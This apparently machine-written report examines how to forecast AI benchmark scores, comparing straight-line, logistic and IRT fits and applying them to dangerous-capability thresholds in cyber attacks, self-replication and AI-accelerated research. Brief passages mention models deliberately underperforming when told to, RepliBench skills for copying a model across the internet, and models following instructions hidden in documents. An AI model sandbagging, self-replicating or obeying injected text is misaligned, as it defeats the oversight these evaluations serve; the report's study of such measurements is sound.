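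During 2025, the best score rose by 2.1 logits on Cybench but by only 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified, counting from o3's score. A forecaster who applied one typical rate to both would have made a large error on at least one. The best score on OSWorld also rose by 2.1 logits, but its maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, so its starting and final scores aren't fully comparable.

The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions happened to cancel. The median forecast among people who answered before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. In addition, OpenAI measured o3's starting score itself, while the final result came from Epoch AI, which found in its own tests that o3 scored no more than 18.7%.

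Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of these ranges contained the result on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, compared with 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. These figures provide little evidence about whether the ranges were generally the right width, because everyone was predicting the same outcomes on only five benchmarks.

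The participants weren't typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their generally good record may show only that people who expected fast progress were right about 2025, not that surveys are reliable in other years.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of forecasting geopolitical questions) and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

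Todd's own forecasts for 2026 were much too low. In August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 27% on FrontierMath, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters on both benchmarks.

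The FrontierMath comparison overstates the forecast's error because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026. If the old version had a ceiling of 57%, a model that solves 94% of sound problems would have scored about 54% on it. The forecast of 32% would still have been much too low, but by about 20 points instead of 60. GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 50% on the old version in March.

Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged gains at low scores, and now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as similar to one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. The logit scale supports this, since the first two gains are 0.71 and 0.81 logits and the third is only 0.20. But doublings are similar in size only at low scores. Going from 40%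 to 80% takes 1.8 logits, and scores above 50% can't double.

Forecasts of time horizons were also too low. Most forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but a model reached that in April. Todd's forecast of six hours was still on track in October. The largest miss was a survey forecast unrelated to benchmark curves. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

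Todd chose which forecasts to review, so they aren't a random sample, and some were informal. Still, people who relied on judgment sometimes wrongly assumed that the old pace would continue, which was also the mistake in using straight lines in 2024.

### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

Developers also need forecasts before an expensive training run. They can train several small models the same way they plan to train the large one, then extrapolate from the small models' scores. Because the training method stays fixed, these forecasts are easier to test than forecasts by date, but they leave out improvements in training methods.

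Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how benchmark performance changes with a model's loss on its training text. Performance closely followed a straight line after a suitable transformation in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

Accuracy depends heavily on how much more compute the target model used than the models in the fit. The direct methods of Krajewski and colleagues missed by about 2 points, but their largest models used at most 6.7 times the compute of the models in the fit. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts remained useful when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. When the fit included only smaller models, the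 errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable.

Forecasts are particularly bad when the small models score near zero. Suppose two models score 1% and 2% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, and the second used ten times as much compute. A logistic curve through these scores predicts 14% after three more tenfold increases in compute. The prediction would be 47% if the second model had solved one more task, and 1% if it had solved one fewer.

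van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get more information from such weak models. They make each task easier by showing the model part of a worked solution, either the opening portion or a version with randomly hidden words. They then measure accuracy at 11 levels of help and fit one equation to all the results:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

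C is the logarithm of the model's compute or size, and H is the amount of help. F is a flat minimum score, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. Extra help raises scores much as extra compute does, so the fit can estimate how much compute a given amount of help is equivalent to. Setting H to 0 then gives a forecast for the original benchmark.

This method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 points for an ordinary logistic curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores. The average of the forecasts from the two kinds of hint was more accurate than the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. The main comparison deliberately covers benchmarks on which some models scored zero, so the ordinary curve would probably do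 better where every model has a reasonable score.

Hinting needs worked solutions, and only one of the study's five model families was a series trained with a single method for this kind of test. Random variation between training runs also affected the error. In a version where a stronger model helped choose each word, the average error in that series was 3.3 points with repeated training runs at most sizes, but 10.2 points with only the original run at each size.

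Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether the link between compute and scores lasts as training methods change. For each amount of compute, they estimated a score that only 2% of models should exceed. They fitted this limit to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, using three pairs of periods and the same six benchmarks as Pimpale and colleagues.

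One study compared a logistic curve with a constant, a step function and a more flexible curve, each fitted so that 98% of scores would fall below it. On later models, the actual share differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points for the logistic curve, 2.4 for the flexible curve and 3.6 for the constant. The logistic curve did well with few parameters, but it beat the flexible curve by only 0.2 points, and the study didn't include a straight line. It also excluded later models whose compute fell outside the range of the earlier ones, so it didn't test extrapolation to larger models.

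The limit stayed fairly stable on four benchmarks. On MATH Level 5, it kept rising because newer models did better with the same compute. A forecaster using compute alone would have missed that improvement, even with an assumed ceiling.

An S-curve also seems to fit how scores change with the compute spent on reinforcement learning after the main training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that a logistic-type curve gave much more stable fits than a power law when predicting success rates from the logarithm of that compute. This is a reason to prefer a curve with a limit for reinforcement learning, though the comparison again did not include a straight line.

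### Line, logistic curve or IRT?

No published test seems to compare all three main methods, a straight line, a logistic curve and an IRT trend, on the same later benchmark scores. Pimpale and colleagues compare direct and ability-based forecasts, but use a logistic curve for both. Epoch AI compares trends in ability but doesn't convert them into scores. Ho and colleagues found almost no difference between an S-curve and a clipped line, but they were filling gaps in existing results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* considers seven ways of rescaling scores, including logits and unchanged percentages, but also for filling gaps. Krajewski and colleagues test a line against a logistic curve on larger models and find similar errors, but both curves predict scores from loss, not time.

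The GPQA Diamond scores given earlier allow a small test of two of the methods. A line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, extended by six months, predicts 95%, and a logistic curve with a 25% guessing floor predicts 91%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.1%, so the line was closer.

However, the same line reaches 100% only three months later, and the logistic curve's 3-point miss is less than twice the standard error of a score on 198 questions. The logistic curve's prediction was too low because progress in logits had been faster than its past average. The line happened to offset that error because it doesn't account for the ceiling.

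A proper comparison would need many benchmarks and cutoff dates, with separate results for low, medium and high scores. The IRT forecasts would have to use only abilities, difficulties and slopes estimated from data available at each cutoff. Otherwise, later scores would help place a hard benchmark on the scale, and the method would look better at predicting those scores than it was.

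## How far does the choice move forecasts of dangerous capabilities?

Developers' safety frameworks set *dangerous-capability thresholds*, levels of skill at which a model could help cause serious harm without safeguards, but usually describe them in words. A forecaster who wants a date has to choose a benchmark to stand in for the skill and a score that counts as having it. A score of 50% has no special connection to harm, though forecasters may be drawn to it because researchers often quote time horizons and task difficulties at that level.

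### One success or twenty in a row

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a computer system each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 = 0.87

This model would be very useful to an attacker who needs only one success, even though its average score is 2%. A forecast of when the average reaches 50% would give a date years too late for that threat. For a 20-step plan that fails if any step fails, the date would be too early, because the model needs a 96.6% success rate on each step to have an even chance of finishing.

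The table shows the success rate needed in each of four situations for a 50% overall chance of success. The last column assumes that the logit of the score rises by one a year.

| What has to happen | Success rate needed | Date, compared with a 50% score |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 100 attempts | 0.7% | 5.0 years earlier |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 6.7% | 2.6 years earlier |
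| Success on a single attempt | 50% | the same |
| 20 successes in a row | 96.6% | 3.3 years later |

These gaps come from the choice of threshold alone. The choice of curve adds more error, mostly at very low and very high scores. The curves fitted earlier to scores of 12%, 27% and 50% all reach 50% at about the same time, but they reach 99% anywhere between year 4.65 and year 9.6. They differ less at low scores. Extended backwards, the straight line is at 2% about half a year before year 0, and the logistic curve is there nearly two years before. If one success in many attempts is enough to make a capability dangerous, AI systems may already have passed the threshold by the time a forecaster has three usable scores.

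Some thresholds fall near the middle of the scale, where the choice of curve hardly matters. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models against human experts. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with PhDs average only 38% on its open-ended biology questions, and models first beat them in 2024. A straight line and a logistic curve fitted to scores near 38% would have given similar dates for when models would pass the experts.

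The table's first two rows depend on the attempts being independent, which they often aren't. An average of 2% could mean a 2% chance against every target, or certain success against 2 targets in 100 and no chance against the rest. In the second case, trying again on the same target achieves nothing. Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath fell between these two cases. If the model had a 29% chance of solving each problem in every run, it would have solved practically all of them at least once, but it solved only 46%. An attacker who can move on to other targets avoids some of this problem, since success against any of the easy ones is enough.

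Attempts also have to take little time and money, and success has to be easy to recognise. These conditions hold for a good deal of hacking but much less for laboratory work, because a failed experiment uses up time and materials and may not reveal what went wrong.

### What a score of zero leaves open

Models often fail every task on a new test of a dangerous skill. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

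p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 trials, p is 13.9%, so a model that fails all 20 could still have a true success rate near 14%. At that rate, an attacker who used it five times would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Ruling out a rate of 2% with the same confidence takes 149 trials without a success.

This uncertainty makes early fits much less reliable. Suppose one model solves none of 20 tasks, and a model released a year later solves 5. The forecast date for reaching higher scores depends on the first model's true success rate. The logistic forecasts below use three possible values for that rate and treat the second model's 25% as exact.

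| True rate behind the zero | Time from second model to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 18 months | 55 months |
| 5% | 7 months | 21 months |
| 1% | 4 months | 11 months |

Fitting only these two results by binomial likelihood gives an infinitely steep curve. To get a sensible answer, the forecaster needs results from more models or an assumption about how fast scores can rise.

Leaving out the zeros creates a different error, which makes the forecast date too late. A model with a true success rate of 2% will solve none of 20 tasks about two thirds of the time. If it solves one, its score is 5%, which is almost a full logit too high. Without the zeros, the early scores that remain are therefore too high, and the fitted curve rises too slowly.

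A zero can also reflect weak testing. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model for cyber tasks. The model's score on the tasks used to develop these improvements rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13% of its earlier text budget to reach 25%. AISI also found that models can deliberately underperform when told to, although it had not caught any deliberately underperforming in its normal tests.

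### AISI's scores by level of difficulty

AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. By late 2025, they completed 50%. Also in 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task, which usually takes a person more than ten years of experience. An average over all four levels would have shown a steady rise but would not have shown this first expert-level success, which probably matters more than the rise to someone worried about a single serious attack.

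The Trends Report also covers RepliBench, AISI's benchmark of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing identity checks and buying computing power. On 11 of the 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

AISI says the report should not be read as a forecast, but people do extrapolate from figures like these two. If we treat them as exactly 5% and 60%, 2.4 years apart, a straight line and a logistic curve through them both reach 90% around late 2026. The choice of curve matters more for 99%, which the line reaches in early 2027 and the logistic curve in summer 2028.

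Either date would be hard to interpret. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worst at the later ones, copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. If a model's success rates on four stages were 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, its average would be 60%, but its chance of completing all four in a row would be about 9%. The tasks are also simplified, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to.

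### From eight months to 4.7

AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI concentrates on the 80% horizon and limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

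In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports both figures and notes that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours is a thirtyfold increase, or 4.9 doublings. This takes 39 months at the November rate and 23 at the February rate. Counting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, that gives December 2028 and August 2027. The next table adds a version in which the first doubling takes 4.7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. It also adds a longer target of 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work.

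| Assumed doubling time | From 16 minutes to 8 hours | From 16 minutes to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 39 months | 74 months |
| 4.7 months | 23 months | 44 months |
| 4.7 months, then 10% shorter each time | 19 months | 29 months |

Most of the 16-month difference between the first two rows came from newer models and from the period covered. The type of curve had little to do with it, because both rows assume exponential growth. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the chart in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023. Starting the trend at a break is partly a choice of functional form, since it amounts to fitting a bent line and extending only the last piece. AISI doesn't publish a version that changes one thing at a time, so we can't work out exactly how much each change contributed. No single model was responsible for the faster rate.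 When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which changes the 23-month forecast by three months at most.

Changing only the curve moves the forecast by 4 months for the 8-hour target and 15 months for the longer one (the difference between the last two rows). For forecasts of the next year or so, it therefore matters most whether the data are current. The shape of the curve becomes more important further out.

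The data went out of date almost at once. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the token limit. Taken at face value, these results mean that models passed an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2026, at least eight months earlier than the faster trend predicted and about two years earlier than the slower one did.

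Six tasks are a small sample, though. A model that could do only 61% of tasks of this length would still have about a 5% chance of passing six chosen at random. Without the token limit, there were too few failures for AISI to calculate horizons.

The token limit keeps scores low enough for the trend to be measured. AISI used up to 100 million tokens in other tests and thought performance would probably improve with more. Newer models gain the most from a larger budget, so a fixed limit probably understates both how capable the best models are and how fast they are improving. AISI found a similar pace on METR's software tasks, with a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included.

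Later evidence comes mostly from *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one AISI range, a 32-step attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The 95% Wilson interval for the second success rate is 11% to 60%, so an attacker with five independent attempts would have a 44% to 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

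On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which has no planted flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet. These results don't give a new doubling time, but they make it hard to believe the eight-month rate still holds.

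### TakeoverBench's two kinds of curve

The website TakeoverBench tracks AI progress towards nine dangerous capabilities. It uses one benchmark for each, such as Cybench for cyber attacks, RepliBench for self-replication and the Virology Capability Test for biological weapons. According to TakeoverBench's *Benchmarks*, the site projects progress by fitting logistic curves to record scores on benchmarks with a maximum, and exponential curves to measures without one. It then shifts each projection so that it starts at the latest record.

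That is a reasonable way to avoid impossible scores, but it makes the projections hard to compare, because a logistic projection has to flatten near 100% while an exponential one never flattens. If one capability seems to level off and another shoots upwards, the difference may come from how they were measured rather than how dangerous they are.

For METR's time horizon, the choice of curve moves the forecast by about ten months. TakeoverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 12% on this measure, which would fit a scale on which 100% means 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every 4.2 months, an exponential curve goes from 12% to 90% in about 12 months. A logistic curve with the same starting score and initial speed takes 22 months, because it slows as it approaches 100%. The exponential is the better choice here because 100% is not a real limit, and a horizon can exceed 40 hours.

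Old data can cause even larger errors. One version of the page lists a best Cybench score of 55%, with no update for six months, although models had reached 82% by the end of 2025, a difference of 1.3 logits. A projection that starts at the latest record in the database carries that whole error into every later date, along with any luck in the record itself.

A score of 100% isn't a danger threshold either. TakeoverBench lists one model at 85% on a test of *situational awareness*, which includes a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it, and another at 48% on the virology test. These scores don't show that situational awareness is closer to causing harm than virology ability.

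### When the threshold is a rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is unusual because it is a doubling of the company's pace of progress, with AI as a plausible cause, rather than a particular score.

METR examined the question at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment. It found that progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but this finding covers only well-specified tasks. News coverage tended to omit that condition. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for instance, opens with the claim that the company is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year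 ago.

METR's 1.9-fold estimate from Anthropic's version of the ECI depends partly on which models are in the fit. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, and this matched the points quite well. The same problem arose with Epoch AI's data on reasoning models.

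| Measure | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's index, earlier estimate | about 1.7 |
| Anthropic's index, jump plus a steeper line | 1.63 |
| The index with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 |

The last row is from another company, so it can't be used to judge Anthropic, but it shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Cotra, Denain and their co-author fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Log-perplexity, the measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, a roughly sevenfold increase in pace. If a company had to report a doubling of its pace, it would be far over the threshold on this scale but might be under it on an ability index.

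METR has since suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This could explain the mismatch, in which OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend while the ECI and another index, MCI, don't. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its usual reports. Kaplan points out a more basic difference, which is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. A limit based only on loss would miss any dangerous skill that comes from that stage.

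The second condition, that AI is a plausible cause, is just as hard to check. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread still active in late 2026, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning training arrived, and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's own twofold speed-up came in late 2025. It could therefore be the same one-time effect of reasoning training, arriving a year later. The two explanations predict different things. If reasoning training is the cause, Anthropic's line should stay at its new slope. If AI is increasingly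 doing the research, the line should keep getting steeper. A year of data is too little to tell.

Small differences in wording have already mattered. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of Anthropic's report had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The data are too noisy to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the two figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

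Anthropic's February report, an earlier attempt to assess the same risk, relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions too coarse. Productivity figures are also easy to misread. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, as a best guess, that making employees work four times as fast would speed up AI progress by only 1.75 times, since progress also depends on other inputs. It doubts the fourfold figure, but believing it would have cut the expected wait for an automated coder from four years to 1.3, a larger shift than most choices of curve produce.

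In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Counting expected progress avoids waiting for a speed-up to show in the data, but it also makes extrapolation part of the threshold.

### From benchmark scores to real harm

Even an accurate forecast of a score can be a poor forecast of harm. AISI's two ranges with published success rates are small networks without active defenders, and the attacker starts with access. AISI says its evidence can't show how these skills would work against defended systems, or when AI will reach any particular threshold. The scores can also understate the danger, because a determined attacker could get more from the same model than AISI does with its token limit and simple tools.

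Studies with people come closer to measuring harm. AISI found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). That odds ratio would mean a 34% success rate with AI if 10% of the internet group succeeded, and 67% if 30% did. Someone would still have to carry out the protocol, and the models AISI tested had trouble completing even a computer-based DNA design task from start to finish.

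Judgment is another gap between benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests, and that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks where success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. Forecasts based on automatically marked benchmarks may therefore be too early for dangerous capabilities that depend on judgment, but roughly right for others.

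### Too late or too early

Recent forecasts have more often underestimated progress. The forecasts for Cybench were far too low. In January 2026, Cotra's central forecast for METR's 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but the estimate for a model released in February was already about 12 hours. In June, the cyber security agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

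If a forecast dates a dangerous capability too late, there is little time to respond before openly available models have it too. AISI's Trends Report cites estimates that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. Developers can restrict access to a proprietary model, but nobody can recall an open one after its release. AISI's two trends are 16 months apart, which is at least twice that lag, so if the lag held, a forecast that was 16 months late would predict the capability only after open models already had it.

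Early warnings have drawbacks too. The same cyber skills help defenders find and fix weaknesses, so restricting a model too soon keeps it from them. Safeguards cost money, and officials who prepare for a danger that doesn't arrive may take the next warning less seriously.

A simple calculation shows how to balance the two. Suppose each month of being unprepared costs L, and each month of preparing too early costs E. Planning for a later date is worthwhile only until the chance that the capability has already arrived reaches

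E / (E + L)

If being ready a month late is nine times as bad as being ready a month early, a planner should be ready by the date when there is a 10% chance that the capability has arrived, rather than by the median date. A planner who used Pimpale and colleagues' central date for RE-Bench, December 2026, would have been about a year late.

The start of a forecast's interval depends on the choice of curve at least as much as its central date does. In the reanalysis of METR's results with four trends, the interval for reaching a one-month horizon began in March 2028 under the linear trend and in March 2027 under the quadratic, while the central dates differed by 10 months. A planner who considered only the linear trend would have had no reason to prepare for a one-month horizon in 2027.

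## What can be measured once models solve nearly every task?

When AISI ran the best models without its token limit, they failed too few tasks for it to calculate their time horizons. A forecaster can still extend the trend from older models, but the newest models' scores add almost no information to it.

### A perfect score sets no upper limit

Suppose a model solves every task on a benchmark. Under the two-parameter model, the log-likelihood of that result is

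Σ ln σ(a_j(θ − b_j))

and its slope with respect to ability θ is

Σ a_j(1 − P_j)

where P_j is the model's chance of solving task j. Every term in the slope is positive, so a higher ability always fits the result better, and the best-fitting ability is infinite. Software gives a finite answer only because of a penalty, like the one Ho and colleagues use, or a *prior*, an assumption about which abilities are likely before anyone sees the results. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation s, the estimate settles where

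θ / s² = Σ a_j(1 − P_j)

The table applies this to a perfect score on 100 invented tasks, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The last column gives the expected score for each estimate on a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 6.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated ability | Expected score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 7% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 18% |
| 5 | 6.0 | 51% |
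| No prior | infinite | 100% |

The results are the same in every row, so the forecaster's assumption accounts for the whole difference between 7% and 51%. All that the perfect score itself provides is a lower limit. A model with an ability below 3.5 would have less than a 5% chance of solving all 100 tasks. (The narrowest prior pulls the estimate slightly below even that.)

Once models score 100%, more information has to be collected to tell a slightly better model from a far better one. Changing the curve doesn't help, because a line, a logistic curve and a probit curve would all be fitted to the same score.

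### Harder tasks and the link to the old ones

A harder benchmark can measure further progress, but its scores continue the old trend only if the two benchmarks are linked, for example by running the same models on both. In the earlier example, a model scored 95% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, which put their difficulties 3 logits apart. If each benchmark has 100 tasks, the standard error of that gap is 0.5 logits, so the true gap could easily be anywhere from 2 to 4 logits. At one logit of progress a year, that range covers two years.

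A model midway between the two benchmarks links them better. It would score about 82% on the old benchmark and 18% on the new one, with a standard error of 0.37. If the new benchmark were 6 logits harder instead of 3, even the midway model would score 95% and 5%, and the standard error would rise to 0.67. A bigger jump in difficulty keeps the new benchmark useful for longer but weakens the link.

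Using more models to link two benchmarks reduces the sampling error, but not errors that the models share. If all the linking models come from developers who trained heavily for the new benchmark, it will look easier than it is. Errors also build up along a chain of benchmarks. A ten-year trend that needs a new benchmark every two years has four links, and if each link has an independent standard error of 0.5, the standard error for the whole chain is 1.0. If two benchmarks share no models or tasks, the estimated difference in difficulty between them depends entirely on the prior.

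The other way to link benchmarks is to keep some old tasks in the new set. A forecaster can hold those tasks' difficulties and discriminations fixed and estimate only the new models' abilities. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses fixed task parameters to put models from different half-years on one scale. This assumes the tasks' parameters haven't changed. If solutions to the shared tasks leak into training data and make them half a logit easier, every later model will look half a logit more able than it is.

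METR has less need of shared models because human working time serves as the difficulty scale for every version of its task set. But when it enlarged the set in January 2026, it didn't rerun models from before 2023. To compare long-run trends, METR (2026) therefore joined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new estimates for later models. The doubling time was still 196 days, although a straight line fitted the points slightly less well. This result is reassuring about the overall trend but less informative about the newest models, whose horizons depend on long tasks that mostly lack measured human times.

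Harder tasks are the most direct remedy, because models fail some of them and those failures can be counted. But they take time and money to write and check, and models may improve faster than people can write new tasks.

### Sixty-seven models above 95%

Models that solve nearly every task in a benchmark still fail some, and item response theory (IRT) can take account of which ones. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried this on six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. A model succeeds on these benchmarks by answering safely, so its "ability" is a tendency to behave safely, not a skill.

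Scores were most crowded on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 attempts by people to draw harmful answers from a model. Of 77 models, 67 answered safely more than 95% of the time. Their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that IRT can distinguish models that look equally safe by raw score.

Much of that separation was already in the raw scores. A model at 95.7% gave 43 unsafe answers, while a model at 99.9% gave one, and a plain logit puts them 3.8 units apart without IRT. IRT mostly stretched the top of the scale and kept the models in nearly the same order. On all six benchmarks, its ranking had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the ranking by raw score.

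The finer distinctions between models are doubtful. The paper gives no standard errors for the 67 abilities, but the uncertainty can be roughly estimated from the number of unsafe answers. If a model gives one unsafe answer in 1,000, the 95% Wilson interval for its true rate runs from 0.2 to 5.6 per 1,000. A model with three unsafe answers is 1.1 logits lower, and chance could easily produce that difference. Errors by the language model that judges the answers could also produce it. A judge that wrongly marked one safe answer in 200 as unsafe would add about five failures to every model's total.

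The size of the gaps also depends on the prior. Spagliardi and colleagues use a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which makes an ability of 6 extremely unlikely, so the prior lowers the estimates for the safest models most. On 1,000 invented tasks of equal difficulty, the gap between a model that fails 43 tasks and a model that fails one would be 3.8 without a prior and 2.1 with theirs. With a standard deviation of 3, it would be 3.3. On HarmBench, another of the benchmarks, some models scored up to 100%, and if a score is truly perfect, the ability estimate is finite only because of the prior.

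Readers can therefore reasonably trust the separation between the bottom and the top of the 67 models, but not the exact distances between models or the order of the leaders. The study also didn't check its estimates against outside evidence, such as whether the models with the highest estimates give fewer unsafe answers to harder prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that safety may not be a single trait, since a model that refuses direct requests for harm might still follow instructions hidden in a document.

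IRT has a more practical use here, which is to find the tasks that still carry information. A task contributes

a_j² × P_j × (1 − P_j)

to the precision of an ability estimate, so the best tasks have high discrimination and a success rate near 50%. By choosing tasks this way for each model, the researchers needed only 51 of the 1,000 Anthropic Red Team prompts to get a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark. The money saved could pay for harder tasks. The method doesn't always work: on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, 3,000 tasks chosen by IRT gave a correlation of only 0.82, while random choice reached 0.9 with about 556.

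### Judging how a model got the right answer

Two models can both solve a task even if one reaches the answer directly and the other makes several mistakes first. Pass/fail scoring doesn't capture this difference, but the transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did, may show it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether transcripts of correct answers reveal how capable a model is.

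The researchers simulated saturation using unsaturated benchmarks. They grouped models by half-year of release and, for each group, counted a task as saturated if the three most able models from the previous half-year had all solved it. They used the remaining, harder tasks only to measure the new models' true ability with IRT. They aimed to predict that ability from correct solutions to the saturated tasks alone.

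The tasks came from four fields. The science tasks included GPQA Diamond and part of Humanity's Last Exam, and the mathematics tasks included three years of the AIME competition. The coding tasks included a 50-task version of SWE-bench and all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The cybersecurity tasks came from Cybench and InterCode.

The best method was *pairwise judging*. A language model reads two correct transcripts for the same task and predicts which came from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders to offset any bias towards the transcript shown first. Comparisons among older models, whose abilities are known, show how the judge's choices translate into differences in ability. Comparisons between old and new models then place each new model on the same ability scale.

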